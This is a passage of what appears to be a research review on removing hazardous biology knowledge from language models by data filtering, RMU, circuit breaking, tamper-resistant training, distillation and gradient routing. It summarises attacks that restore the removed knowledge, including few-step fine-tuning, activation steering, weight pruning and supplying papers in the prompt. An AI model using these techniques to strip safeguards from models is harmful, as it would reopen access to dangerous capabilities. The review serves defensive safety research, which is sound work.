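Here f is the amount of fine-tuning data and v is a constant. P shrinks as pretraining continues, but G, which Barnett calls the transfer gap, does not, so only data on the subject can reduce the loss that comes from G.

The gap was 0.17 for new mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in a fictional world. By the end of pretraining, P had fallen to between 0.04 and 0.05 for both. Under the fitted law, unlimited further pretraining would therefore remove about 20% of the remaining reducible loss on the mathematics papers, but only 2% on the biographies. That makes sense, because general pretraining data doesn't contain facts about invented people, such as where they were born.

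A removed subject made up largely of arbitrary details should resemble the biographies, and one that follows from kept subjects should resemble the mathematics papers. Most hazardous subjects probably contain some of each. However, Barnett tested only one model size, so the study doesn't show whether more parameters would shrink the gap in cases where more pretraining does not. The values of G are also hard to compare between kinds of data. For example, the genome of a house cat had a gap of only 0.55, which Barnett attributes to the genome containing little that any model could learn.

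Rathi and Radford say the trend might eventually reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn the subject from the few samples the filter missed, or from a handful of examples in its prompt. Filtering would then become more effective as models grow to some size, and less effective beyond it. They call for tests on models above 7 billion parameters.

### When the two effects compete

A larger model gets more from the attacker's text, but it also has a better baseline to catch up with. The law from Bethune and colleagues makes it possible to compare the two effects. Suppose that the baseline's loss on the removed domain falls with model size as

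L = E + B / N^t

with the same floor E as the attacked model. Parity is the point at which A / (N^m · D^d) equals B / N^t. Solving for the amount of text gives

D = (A/B)^(1/d) · N^((t − m)/d)

Whether the attacker needs more text at larger sizes depends on the sign of t − m. This is the rate at which the baseline improves with size, minus the rate at which the attacked model improves with size when the attack text stays the same. The value of d affects only how strong the trend is. With the exponents for medical papers (m = 0.18 and d = 0.05) and three invented values of t, a model 10 times larger would need the following:

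| t (baseline's improvement with size) | (t − m)/d | Text needed for parity at 10 times the size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 2.5 times as much |
| 0.18 | 0 | the same amount |
| 0.16 | −0.4 | 0.4 times as much |

Small differences in slope change the answer a lot because the formula divides them by 0.05. Rounding m to two decimal places is enough to shift the answer by about a quarter, and the error in fitting m could easily be larger than the rounding error. Published scaling laws are not precise enough to settle whether resistance rises or falls with model size.

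They also lack the most important number, the value of m for a filtered model after an attack. Rathi and Radford's flatter line implies that, before an attack, a filtered model improves more slowly with size than the baseline does. If this is still true after fine-tuning, m is smaller than t and resistance grows with size. But if a little text is enough for the model to apply its general abilities to the subject, m could equal or exceed t, and larger models would be as easy to attack as small ones, or easier.

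In this simple model, the fixed-budget test and tokens to parity always agree on the direction of the trend. With a fixed amount of attack text, the ratio of the attacked model's reducible loss to the baseline's changes as N^(t − m), which rises or falls together with D. If real experiments using the two measures find opposite trends, either the experiments differ in some other way, such as the kind of text, or the law is too simple. For example, d might increase with model size, so that larger models start further behind but improve faster with each additional token.

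### A wide gap can be cheap to close

The number of fine-tuning tokens needed to recover a capability depends on both the initial gap in loss and how fast that gap closes. Suppose a small filtered model starts with a loss 0.2 above its baseline and halves the gap every 20,000 tokens. It gets within 0.01 of the baseline after about 86,000 tokens. A larger model that starts 0.4 above its baseline but halves the gap every 10,000 tokens needs only about 53,000. Its larger initial gap adds one more halving, but each halving takes half as many tokens.

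These figures are invented, but real attacks show that the starting gap is a poor guide to how quickly a model recovers. Rathi and Radford's RMU model lost most of its very wide gap almost at once, and a model that never learned the subject can also catch up quickly. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, with 1.03 billion parameters, matched its baseline's loss on medical papers after about 100,000 tokens. That is less text than the smallest amount Bethune and colleagues used to fit their law, so even the best available scaling law for fine-tuning is little help in predicting how such a fast recovery should change with size.

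## Post-hoc unlearning: tests on models that had already learned the subject

Rathi and Radford's RMU model recovered quickly, and other researchers had seen similar recoveries in 2024 and 2025 in larger models that had learned the removed subject during ordinary pretraining. Much of that work tried to find out whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights after unlearning.

### How the methods work

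Li et al. (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU as a way to make a finished model bad at hazardous subjects while keeping its general abilities. The method works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. The developer collects some text from the removed domain and some ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, and chooses one layer of the network. They then draw a random vector u of length 1, fix a large multiplier c, and fine-tune the model to reduce

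L = ‖a′(removed text) − c·u‖² + α‖a′(ordinary text) − a(ordinary text)‖²

Here a is the original model's activations at the chosen layer, and a′ is the activations of the model in training. The first term pulls the activations for any text from the removed domain towards the same meaningless vector. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text as they were, and α sets the balance between the two. The later layers then receive little useful information when a question touches the removed domain. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* argues mathematically that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

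An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* took the model's activations for "You are a novice at" some topic, subtracted those for "You are an expert at" it, and pushed the model's activations in the resulting direction. A random direction also works, so the method evidently only has to disrupt the activations, not give the model a beginner's view of the subject. The early version also changed the weights of only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it, which saved enough memory to treat a model with 34 billion parameters.

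Entropy maximisation instead trains the model to give all possible next tokens equal probability on text from the removed domain, and to predict as usual on other text. Unlike gradient ascent, it has a natural end point. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used both methods to remove Korean from a small model trained on English and Korean. Entropy maximisation raised the loss on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4, about what guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary would give. Gradient ascent, combined with normal training on English, raised it to 35.1, which means the model gave the correct tokens practically no probability. The loss on English rose by less than 0.2 in both cases.

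Circuit breaking, also known as representation rerouting, is similar to RMU, but it turns the activations for unwanted text at right angles to their original direction rather than towards a random vector. In tamper-resistant training (TAR), the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the attacks fail. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* reported that its safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning.

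### Recovered or newly taught?

RMU appeared to work on ordinary tests. It cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by only one percentage point. Li et al. already knew that fine-tuning on the removed text would bring the capability back. That alone did not prove the knowledge had survived, because the fine-tuning text contained the subject and could have taught it again.

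Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates the two explanations. They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. A method has removed this fact only if the weights it produces would have been no different, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been 1949. In symbols,

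I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity helps to predict the other.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment. They assembled facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, chosen so that learning some would not help a model guess the rest. They used unlearning to try to remove all of the facts from a model, then fine-tuned it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Since the fine-tuning could not have taught the model those 157 answers, any accuracy well above guessing had to come from information still in its weights.

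The test used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on ordinary text, and training on wrong answers. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the domains meant to be kept fell by no more than 5%. After the attack, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. This ratio somewhat overstates the attack's success, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the original's margin over guessing.

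Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the domains it was meant to preserve dropped to 25%. Fine-tuning still recovered most of the dates, so the need to protect other abilities does not explain the failure.

They also checked the test on a case where they knew the information was still there. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31% after the same kind of fine-tuning.

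Deeb and Roger got a different result when they taught invented birthdays to the whole model by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the normal way. RMU still failed, but the recovery ratio for the other two methods was below 35%. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallow and so easier to erase. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that the many unlearning benchmarks that first teach a model fictional facts and then remove them may make a method look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

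With this design, a low score after the attack does not prove that the knowledge was removed, because a method might hide each fact separately, so that fine-tuning on some would not uncover the others. The design also works only for facts, because nobody can divide a skill such as programming into halves so that practice on one doesn't help with the other.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this by fine-tuning on text that had little to do with the test questions. Fine-tuning on ten samples from the kept text was enough to bring the RMU version of Zephyr-7B from 29.9% back to 61.6% on the WMDP biology questions, against 64.4% for the original model. They also trained another copy of the model to refuse questions on the subject, and the same attack brought that copy back to 57.0%, so by this measure RMU was no more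 durable than refusal training.

Some of their attacks involved no training, so they could not have taught the model anything. Cancelling RMU's shift in the activations, without changing the weights, restored accuracy to 64.7%. In another experiment, deleting 0.9% of the weights raised accuracy to 54.0%. RMU's effect therefore seems to depend on a small part of the network, while the knowledge it targets remains available elsewhere. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an analysis of the same pair of models, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

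### Down to a single step

Tamper-resistant methods, which were designed to fix this, did not hold up well either. Deeb and Roger tested representation noising, which is meant to make fine-tuning harder by adding noise to the activations for harmful text. After searching a wide range of learning rates, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model. Qi and colleagues did case studies of representation noising and TAR, then recommended that researchers limit their claims to narrow, clearly defined kinds of attack.

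Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) then compared eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They saved eight versions from each method at different stages of unlearning, added a public TAR model, and ran 11 attacks on all 65 models. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model's weights or activations, and the fine-tuning attacks among them used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For some of the methods, the table gives the best version's accuracy on WMDP biology questions and a score for the quality of its written answers.

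| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Quality of written answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient ascent with training on ordinary text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
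| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Circuit breaking had the best overall balance of forgetting and general ability before any attack. Prompting recovered little of the forgotten knowledge, but tampering recovered almost all of it, so testing with prompts alone would have wrongly suggested that the knowledge was gone. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points.

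TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But the TAR model could barely write fluent text, and making a capability hard to restore is of little use if it breaks the model. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) likewise concluded that tamper-resistant methods had major drawbacks in efficiency, stability and performance on harmless tasks.

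Researchers still compare new methods with RMU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a method that leaves models with lower accuracy on WMDP questions than RMU does, at 8 and 34 billion parameters. The results for circuit breaking show why such a low score is weak evidence that a model will resist fine-tuning to recover the knowledge.

### Model size before any attack

Che and colleagues tested only one size of model, as did most of the recovery studies. Two other papers varied the size but did not try to restore the removed capabilities.

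Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained four models with 20 million to 210 million parameters on 10,000 invented biographies. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people, and the models learned to answer questions about the other half with around 80% accuracy. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the models unlearn the answers to questions about one attribute, such as a person's employer. They tested the models afterwards by asking the question and by giving them the beginning of a biography to complete.

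All four models largely stopped answering the questions, but the larger ones could still complete more of the biographies, so the larger the model, the more it retained that the questions did not reveal. All four had trained on the same biographies, so the trend cannot be due to larger models seeing more data, as it might be in a compute-optimal series.

How often a model had seen a fact had a separate effect. Krishnan and colleagues had repeated some biographies ten times as often as others. In the 20-million-parameter model, unlearning suppressed answers about both groups equally well, but the model retained about 20 percentage points more accuracy in completing the frequent biographies. Common facts were also harder to unlearn than rare ones in OLMo-7B, whose public training data let the researchers count how often each fact appeared. Under compute-optimal scaling, a larger model usually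 also sees more text about the removed domain, so both effects would probably leave more of the removed knowledge in larger models.

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) reported a more favourable result in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on facts about fictional people, then made the models unlearn a tenth of the material. Their method lowers the probability of each original token until it no longer dominates the model's most likely alternatives.

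Before unlearning, larger models retained more of the material. Scores grew roughly as N^0.27 on the original questions and N^0.11 on reworded ones, where N is the number of parameters. A model 10 times larger would score about 1.9 times as high on the original questions and 1.3 times as high on the reworded ones, as long as neither score was close to its maximum. After unlearning, models of all sizes retained a similar amount of the removed material, while the larger ones did better on the material they were meant to keep. An older unlearning method gave the same pattern.

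These findings are compatible with those of Krishnan and colleagues, who found that unlearning worked when models were tested by questioning. Di Gennaro and colleagues also measured what models revealed when questioned. In addition, the Qwen models had learned the facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that unlearning can look unusually thorough in such cases. At most, the 2026 result shows that larger models suffer less collateral damage, and it gives no reason to expect them to resist fine-tuning better.

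### Copying the behaviour into other weights

If the knowledge survives in the old weights, a developer could try to keep the unlearned model's behaviour and discard the weights. Lee and colleagues tested this with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's output probabilities. Companies already use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models.

They first asked what would happen if unlearning looked perfect from a model's outputs. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same size on the English alone. The English-only model was the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and a model that started from random weights. Both students learned to match the teacher closely on Korean text as well as English.

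Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on about 8 million tokens of Korean, trying ten learning rates and recording the most successful attack at each stage. The student that had once been bilingual regained Korean much faster than the teacher, while the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the teacher. The students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. The same thing happened in models with 300 million parameters, where the removed domain was multiplication and division and the kept domain was addition and subtraction.

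This experiment reveals more about where a hidden capability is stored than the recovery studies could. The capability can remain in the inherited weights even when it has almost no effect on the outputs. Training an existing model to match a filtered model's answers, however closely, therefore does not make it equally resistant to recovery.

In practice, a developer who wants a model to unlearn something has no filtered model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used existing methods to make models unlearn either Korean or multiplication and division, then distilled each unlearned model (the teacher) into a randomly initialized one (the student). The students resisted fine-tuning much better than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as well as models trained on filtered data. The students' training text still included Korean, but the teacher's predictions on that text contained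 little information about the language. Developers using this method would therefore not have to find and label all the text about the removed domain, which filtering requires. Unlearning the original model required labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

However, the student can only be as good as its teacher. RMU gave a weaker result than entropy maximisation on arithmetic. Its teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the operations RMU was meant to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the entropy maximisation teacher.

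Distilling into random weights costs about as much as pretraining again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to replace, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. The unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the damaged copy has regained at least 95% of its performance on the kept domain, or has gone through all the pretraining data once.

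More damage gave more resistance but took longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in line with the computation used. For arithmetic, it improved little until α reached about 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. This saves computation for a developer who has already trained a model and would otherwise have to start again. A developer who has not yet begun would use less computation by filtering from the start, if they could label the data well enough, because UNDO comes on top of the original pretraining.

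The method has not yet worked as well on a realistic subject. Lee and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, using WMDP. The method made both RMU and entropy maximisation more resistant, but MMLU accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on average, and the overall trade-off was no better than that of some competing methods. They had to use mild damage (α = 0.25), because at α = 0.6 MMLU accuracy after the repair was 25%, no better than guessing.

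They attribute this to a shortage of training text. They were able to distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to pretrain Gemma, whereas repairing the small language models at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be about 700 billion tokens. Each of the three model sizes also had a different domain removed, so the experiments do not show whether distillation protects larger models better or worse than small ones.

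## A filtered 6.9-billion-parameter model under long attack

The models that best resisted fine-tuning in Lee and colleagues' experiments had never learned the removed subject, but they had only 100 to 300 million parameters. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters, then attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The longest earlier attempt they found to recover hazardous biology knowledge from a model with at least a billion parameters ran for 3,000 steps.

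### Building the filter

The filter started from WMDP's scientific papers on threat-related biology. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms from these papers and then checked each term for relevance to biological risk. O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in a set of labelled biology papers were in the threat-related ones. The final list had 6,178 terms, including some as broad as "inactivated vaccine" and "bioinformatics". The filter flagged any document containing two or more of the terms as suspect.

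The first stage of training used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of academic papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The strong filter removed every suspect document, which was 8.42% of documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the second. The weak filter did the same in the first stage, but in the second it passed suspect documents to a classifier, which rejected only about half of them (4.96% of all documents in that stage). The classifier still used a low threshold, rejecting a document if any passage scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

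The most compute-intensive version of the filter, with the classifier in both stages, increased training computation by 0.83%. About half of that increase came from generating extra examples for the classifier. The labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, in case the same material appeared on the web in those forms.

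All the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text twice to make up for what was removed, so their weaker knowledge of biology was not due to shorter training.

### Removing the shortcuts from the test

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing.

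Removing those 405 questions left 868. The unfiltered model scored 73% on the removed questions and 43% on the rest, while the strongly filtered model scored 49% and 35%. The strongly filtered model would have scored about 40% on the full set, but much of its apparent knowledge would have been skill at spotting the likely option.

They also used a fill-in version of the test with 1,076 questions. It leaves out 197 questions that make no sense without the answer options, such as those where one option is "all of the above".

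Filtering might also have made the models worse at multiple-choice questions in general. To check, the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on about 99,000 practice questions from other subjects. Both models' scores rose by about two percentage points and the difference between them stayed the same, so lack of practice does not explain the gap.

### Before the attack

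The comparison method was circuit breaking, the post-hoc method with the best overall balance in Che and colleagues' tests. One version added latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's activations to bring out the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to resist. The model card for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, published by the non-profit research group that trained the models, gives their scores before any attack:

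| Model | Multiple choice, shortcuts removed | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Circuit breaking with latent adversarial training | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Weak filter and circuit breaking | 25.5% | 26.8% | 56.5% |
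| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |

With either filter, the model scored at about chance on the fill-in questions but still 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. It may have learned something from text the filters missed or from general biology, or the multiple-choice questions may still contain shortcuts.

Neither filter obviously damaged general ability. The strongly filtered model averaged half a point below the unfiltered model, but this difference is too small to interpret, given that the weakly filtered model averaged almost two points above the unfiltered one.

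A much lighter filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the first stage and 2.02% in the second, but it still produced more than half of the strong filter's drop in the fill-in score, lowering it to 29.4%. O'Brien and colleagues did not attack the model trained with this filter, so it is unclear whether such light filtering would also give much resistance.

A developer who looked only at these scores might well choose circuit breaking, which requires no new pretraining and does better on multiple-choice questions than filtering does.

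### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the model by training it on the WMDP collection of threat-related papers, from which the benchmark's makers had also drawn the test questions. They made two passes over the collection, a total of 305 million tokens, or about 0.06% of the number used in pretraining. Two runs changed all the weights, and two trained only small sets of added weights. Each run took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost very roughly a hundred dollars to rent for that time.

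Every model's score rose. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning, but the filtered models were still clearly below that level at the end of the attack.

In their summary of the work, O'Brien and colleagues say that they tested for "tamper-resistance rather than tamper-robustness". A filtered model passes if it stays below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, and they do not expect it to withstand unlimited amounts of good text. The attack ended before the filtered model reached parity on these questions, so we know only that this attack would need more than 305 million tokens to reach it. This figure is not comparable with those of Glarou and Jaggi, who judged parity by loss and whose longest attack used 16 million tokens.

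O'Brien and colleagues describe the improvement over post-hoc safeguards as more than tenfold. The University of Oxford, where some of them work, gave the same figure in a 2025 announcement and said that the filtered model had resisted training on up to 25,000 papers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) goes further, citing the study and Rathi and Radford's as showing that filtering takes "orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute to undo". The 6.9-billion-parameter experiment supports one order of magnitude. The ratio for this attack could be much higher, since nobody continued training until the filtered models caught up, but it could be lower for a better attack.

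A better attack may exist. The published curves average the four runs, whereas a real attacker would keep whichever worked best. All the runs also used the same learning rate, 0.00002, and the rate has mattered a great deal for post-hoc methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports that some of these methods slowed the recovery of WMDP knowledge at low rates, but that none prevented it once the search over rates was wide enough. A filtered model has less to recover, so its resistance may depend less on the rate, but an experiment with only one rate can't show this.

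Mixing Wikipedia articles into the WMDP papers did not improve the attack. The researchers also attacked the weakly filtered model with 80,000 of the documents their classifier had rated most hazardous. With 150 million tokens of each, the WMDP papers raised scores more than these documents did, especially on the fill-in questions. An attacker with all the removed text, rather than just the highest-rated part, would probably do better.

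In one attack, the researchers left the model's weights unchanged and searched for a perturbation of its activations that would make it answer 32 practice questions correctly. The same perturbation worked well against filtered models on new multiple-choice questions, but not on fill-in ones. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at choosing between options, since a model that had regained the knowledge should have improved on both. If so, multiple-choice scores can overstate recovery even after the obvious shortcuts have been removed.

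### Fine-tuning on harmless text

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve.

As in the tests by Łucki and colleagues, the models could hardly have learned the answers from unrelated text, so those with circuit breaking must still have had the knowledge in their weights. The filtered models evidently had little knowledge to uncover, and this result is better evidence that they lacked it than the main attack provides.

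A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could therefore remove circuit breaking by accident, but it would not undo the effect of filtering unless those documents covered the removed subject.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information about the removed subject when it appears in the prompt. To measure how much this matters, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

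Circuit breaking works better here because it disrupts the model's processing whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information came from. Models with both safeguards did badly whether or not they were given the abstract. They also resisted prompts containing 16 solved examples and disturbed activations better than models with filtering alone. However, circuit breaking added little resistance to fine-tuning, and the strongly filtered model lost about three points on the general tests when the researchers added circuit breaking alone.

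No combination of filtering and circuit breaking withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model first and then supplied the abstract. This would make sense if fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and leaves a filtered model that can use the text it is given as well as before. The two safeguards cover different weaknesses, but only filtering lasts once an attacker has the weights.

How serious this is depends on what the attacker wants from the model. O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model adds little if the attacker could find and read the same documents without it. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to look up a fact, but less convincing if the model can combine many papers, plan work from them and correct a novice's mistakes. Models have become much better at long tasks of this kind since then.

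The same property can be useful in a closed model. A company could serve a filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database on the removed subject only for trusted users, such as registered biologists.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, rather than only leaving them ignorant. Claude rewrote the WMDP papers in two versions. One introduced plausible errors, and the other scrambled the hazardous content into school-level cell biology. Adding these to the second stage of training slightly slowed recovery on multiple-choice questions. It did not help on the other tests, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when wrong, helped the models to guess.

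### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering does not seem to work for every kind of unwanted behaviour. Maini and colleagues had trained two chat models with 1.7 billion parameters, one on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked both and scored how far the models complied with harmful requests, with higher scores meaning fuller compliance:

| Attack | Ordinary data | Filtered data |
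|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuning small added weights | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The filtered model looked safe without an attack. After about 1,200 steps of fine-tuning, it complied as much as the other model, and examples in the prompt made it comply more.

Maini and colleagues suggested that a model may need to see harmful behaviour to learn to avoid it. O'Brien's team think this holds for tendencies, such as being abusive or going along with a bad request, but not for knowledge. A tendency needs no precise information, so a model can pick it up from a few examples, or even from the prompt. The properties of a particular virus, by contrast, are precise, and only a small share of the training documents contain them.

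This fits Donoway and colleagues' distinction between eliciting and teaching, because a model that already writes fluently needs very little new information to become rude. But the evidence for it is thin, because the comparison sets two small chat models against larger ones without chat training, and the filters, attacks and scoring were all different. It also offers little evidence about cases in between. Breaking into computer systems, for instance, requires both specific facts about software and programming skills that no developer would want to filter out.

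### The price of attack text

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to be limited by fine-tuning text rather than computing. They infer that a good fine-tuning set might cost tens of thousands of dollars, based on the $200,000 that WMDP cost to make. If that is right, the text would cost a few hundred times as much as the computing.

The estimate is rough because the $200,000 also paid for the exam questions and for material on chemical and cyber weapons, and the share spent on the biology papers is unknown. The papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, and the money went toward deciding which ones to include. Once someone has published a labelled collection, others can use it to train a classifier that finds similar papers, as the researchers did to build their filter.

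The rejected documents, which a classifier had chosen, worked less well in the attack than papers chosen by experts. This difference may overstate the value of expert selection, because the exam questions came from the experts' papers. Those papers might not have the same advantage in a test of practical usefulness.

The stand-in may also make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. Someone restoring a truly dangerous capability might have to find or write material that isn't in any public index, and would need to know enough to recognise mistakes in it.

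### What one size can show

The experiment shows that filtering can withstand a long attack at 6.9 billion parameters, well above the size of the models in most other studies of filtering. It can't show whether resistance rises or falls with size, because the series has no smaller model to compare. Other studies can't provide that comparison because they used different subjects, texts and measures.

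The models were also weak for their size. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the original WMDP biology questions, and it finished at 52.8%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has only slightly more parameters, scores 72.4%. A better-trained unfiltered model would have given the attacker a higher score to match. But a better-trained filtered model would have known more general biology and might have learned faster from the attacker's papers. It isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

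The researchers named scaling trends as future work. Cost is the likely obstacle, since pretraining at this one size was done under a $476,000 computing contract. Part of the question is cheaper to study because EleutherAI has published about a hundred intermediate versions of most of the models from the first stage of training. Attacking filtered and unfiltered versions from the same points in training would show how resistance changes as a model of fixed size is trained on more data, which a compute-optimal series can't show.

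## Keeping a subject in weights that can be deleted

Data filtering can remove only the text about a subject that the developer finds, and each version of the model needs its own pretraining run. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed confining the subject to weights that the developer can delete, which could ease both problems.

### Gradient routing

After each prediction in training, the software works backwards through the network to find each weight's gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It then uses the gradients to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Setting a weight's gradient to zero stops that weight from learning from the text.

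Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by numbers that depend on the text:

∂̃L/∂v = Σ_u α(v,u) · ∂̃L/∂u · ∂u/∂v

L is the loss, v is the output of one part of the network, and the sum runs over every part u that takes v as an input. The tilde marks gradients that routing may have altered. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. If α is 0 for a connection, no gradient passes back through it. The developer can choose different values of α for different documents or tokens. Routing leaves the prediction unchanged, so the whole network still contributes to it.

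To remove a capability, Cloud and colleagues add extra units to some layers, train the network from scratch, and delete the extra units at the end. During training, text from the domain to be removed updates the extra units normally, but it updates the original units in those layers less, not at all, or in the opposite direction. After the deletion, brief fine-tuning on other text repairs some of the damage.

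The researchers tested this on a model with 28 million parameters and a set of children's stories, a fifth of which contained words such as "forest" or "tree". After removing the forest stories by several methods, they fine-tuned each model on 64 of them. When every forest story had a label, data filtering resisted the fine-tuning best. Routing did about as well as RMU, once the researchers corrected for its general damage to the model, and combining the two did better than either alone. When some of the forest stories had no label, routing beat filtering before and after the fine-tuning, but it made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

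A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters used a subject closer to a real hazard, virology. The researchers picked 20 related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss on WMDP's biology papers by 1.69, but raised it even more on ordinary web text, by 1.94. After 32 steps of repair on web text and 20 steps of retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The biology gap was still 0.17 when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so routing had affected more than those words. Retraining on two papers is too small an attack to show how the model would hold up against a determined attacker.

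### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues identified two weaknesses in this design. Blocking the signal that passes between layers also changes what earlier layers learn, which disrupts training. And some of the weights that carry a layer's results back to the rest of the network can still learn from the unwanted text. In their test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original method finished with about the same losses as a filtered model had after only 20% of its training.

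Their alternative, selective gradient masking, calculates all the gradients in the normal way and then sets some of them to zero just before the weights change. In each layer, the developer designates a few attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a few of the units that process each token separately. The treatment of a text depends on its label:

| Text | Part of the network that makes the prediction | Designated weights | Other weights |
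|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the removed domain | All of it | Learn | Do not learn |
| No confident label | All of it | Learn | Learn |
| Labelled as a kept domain | All except the designated weights | Do not learn | Learn |

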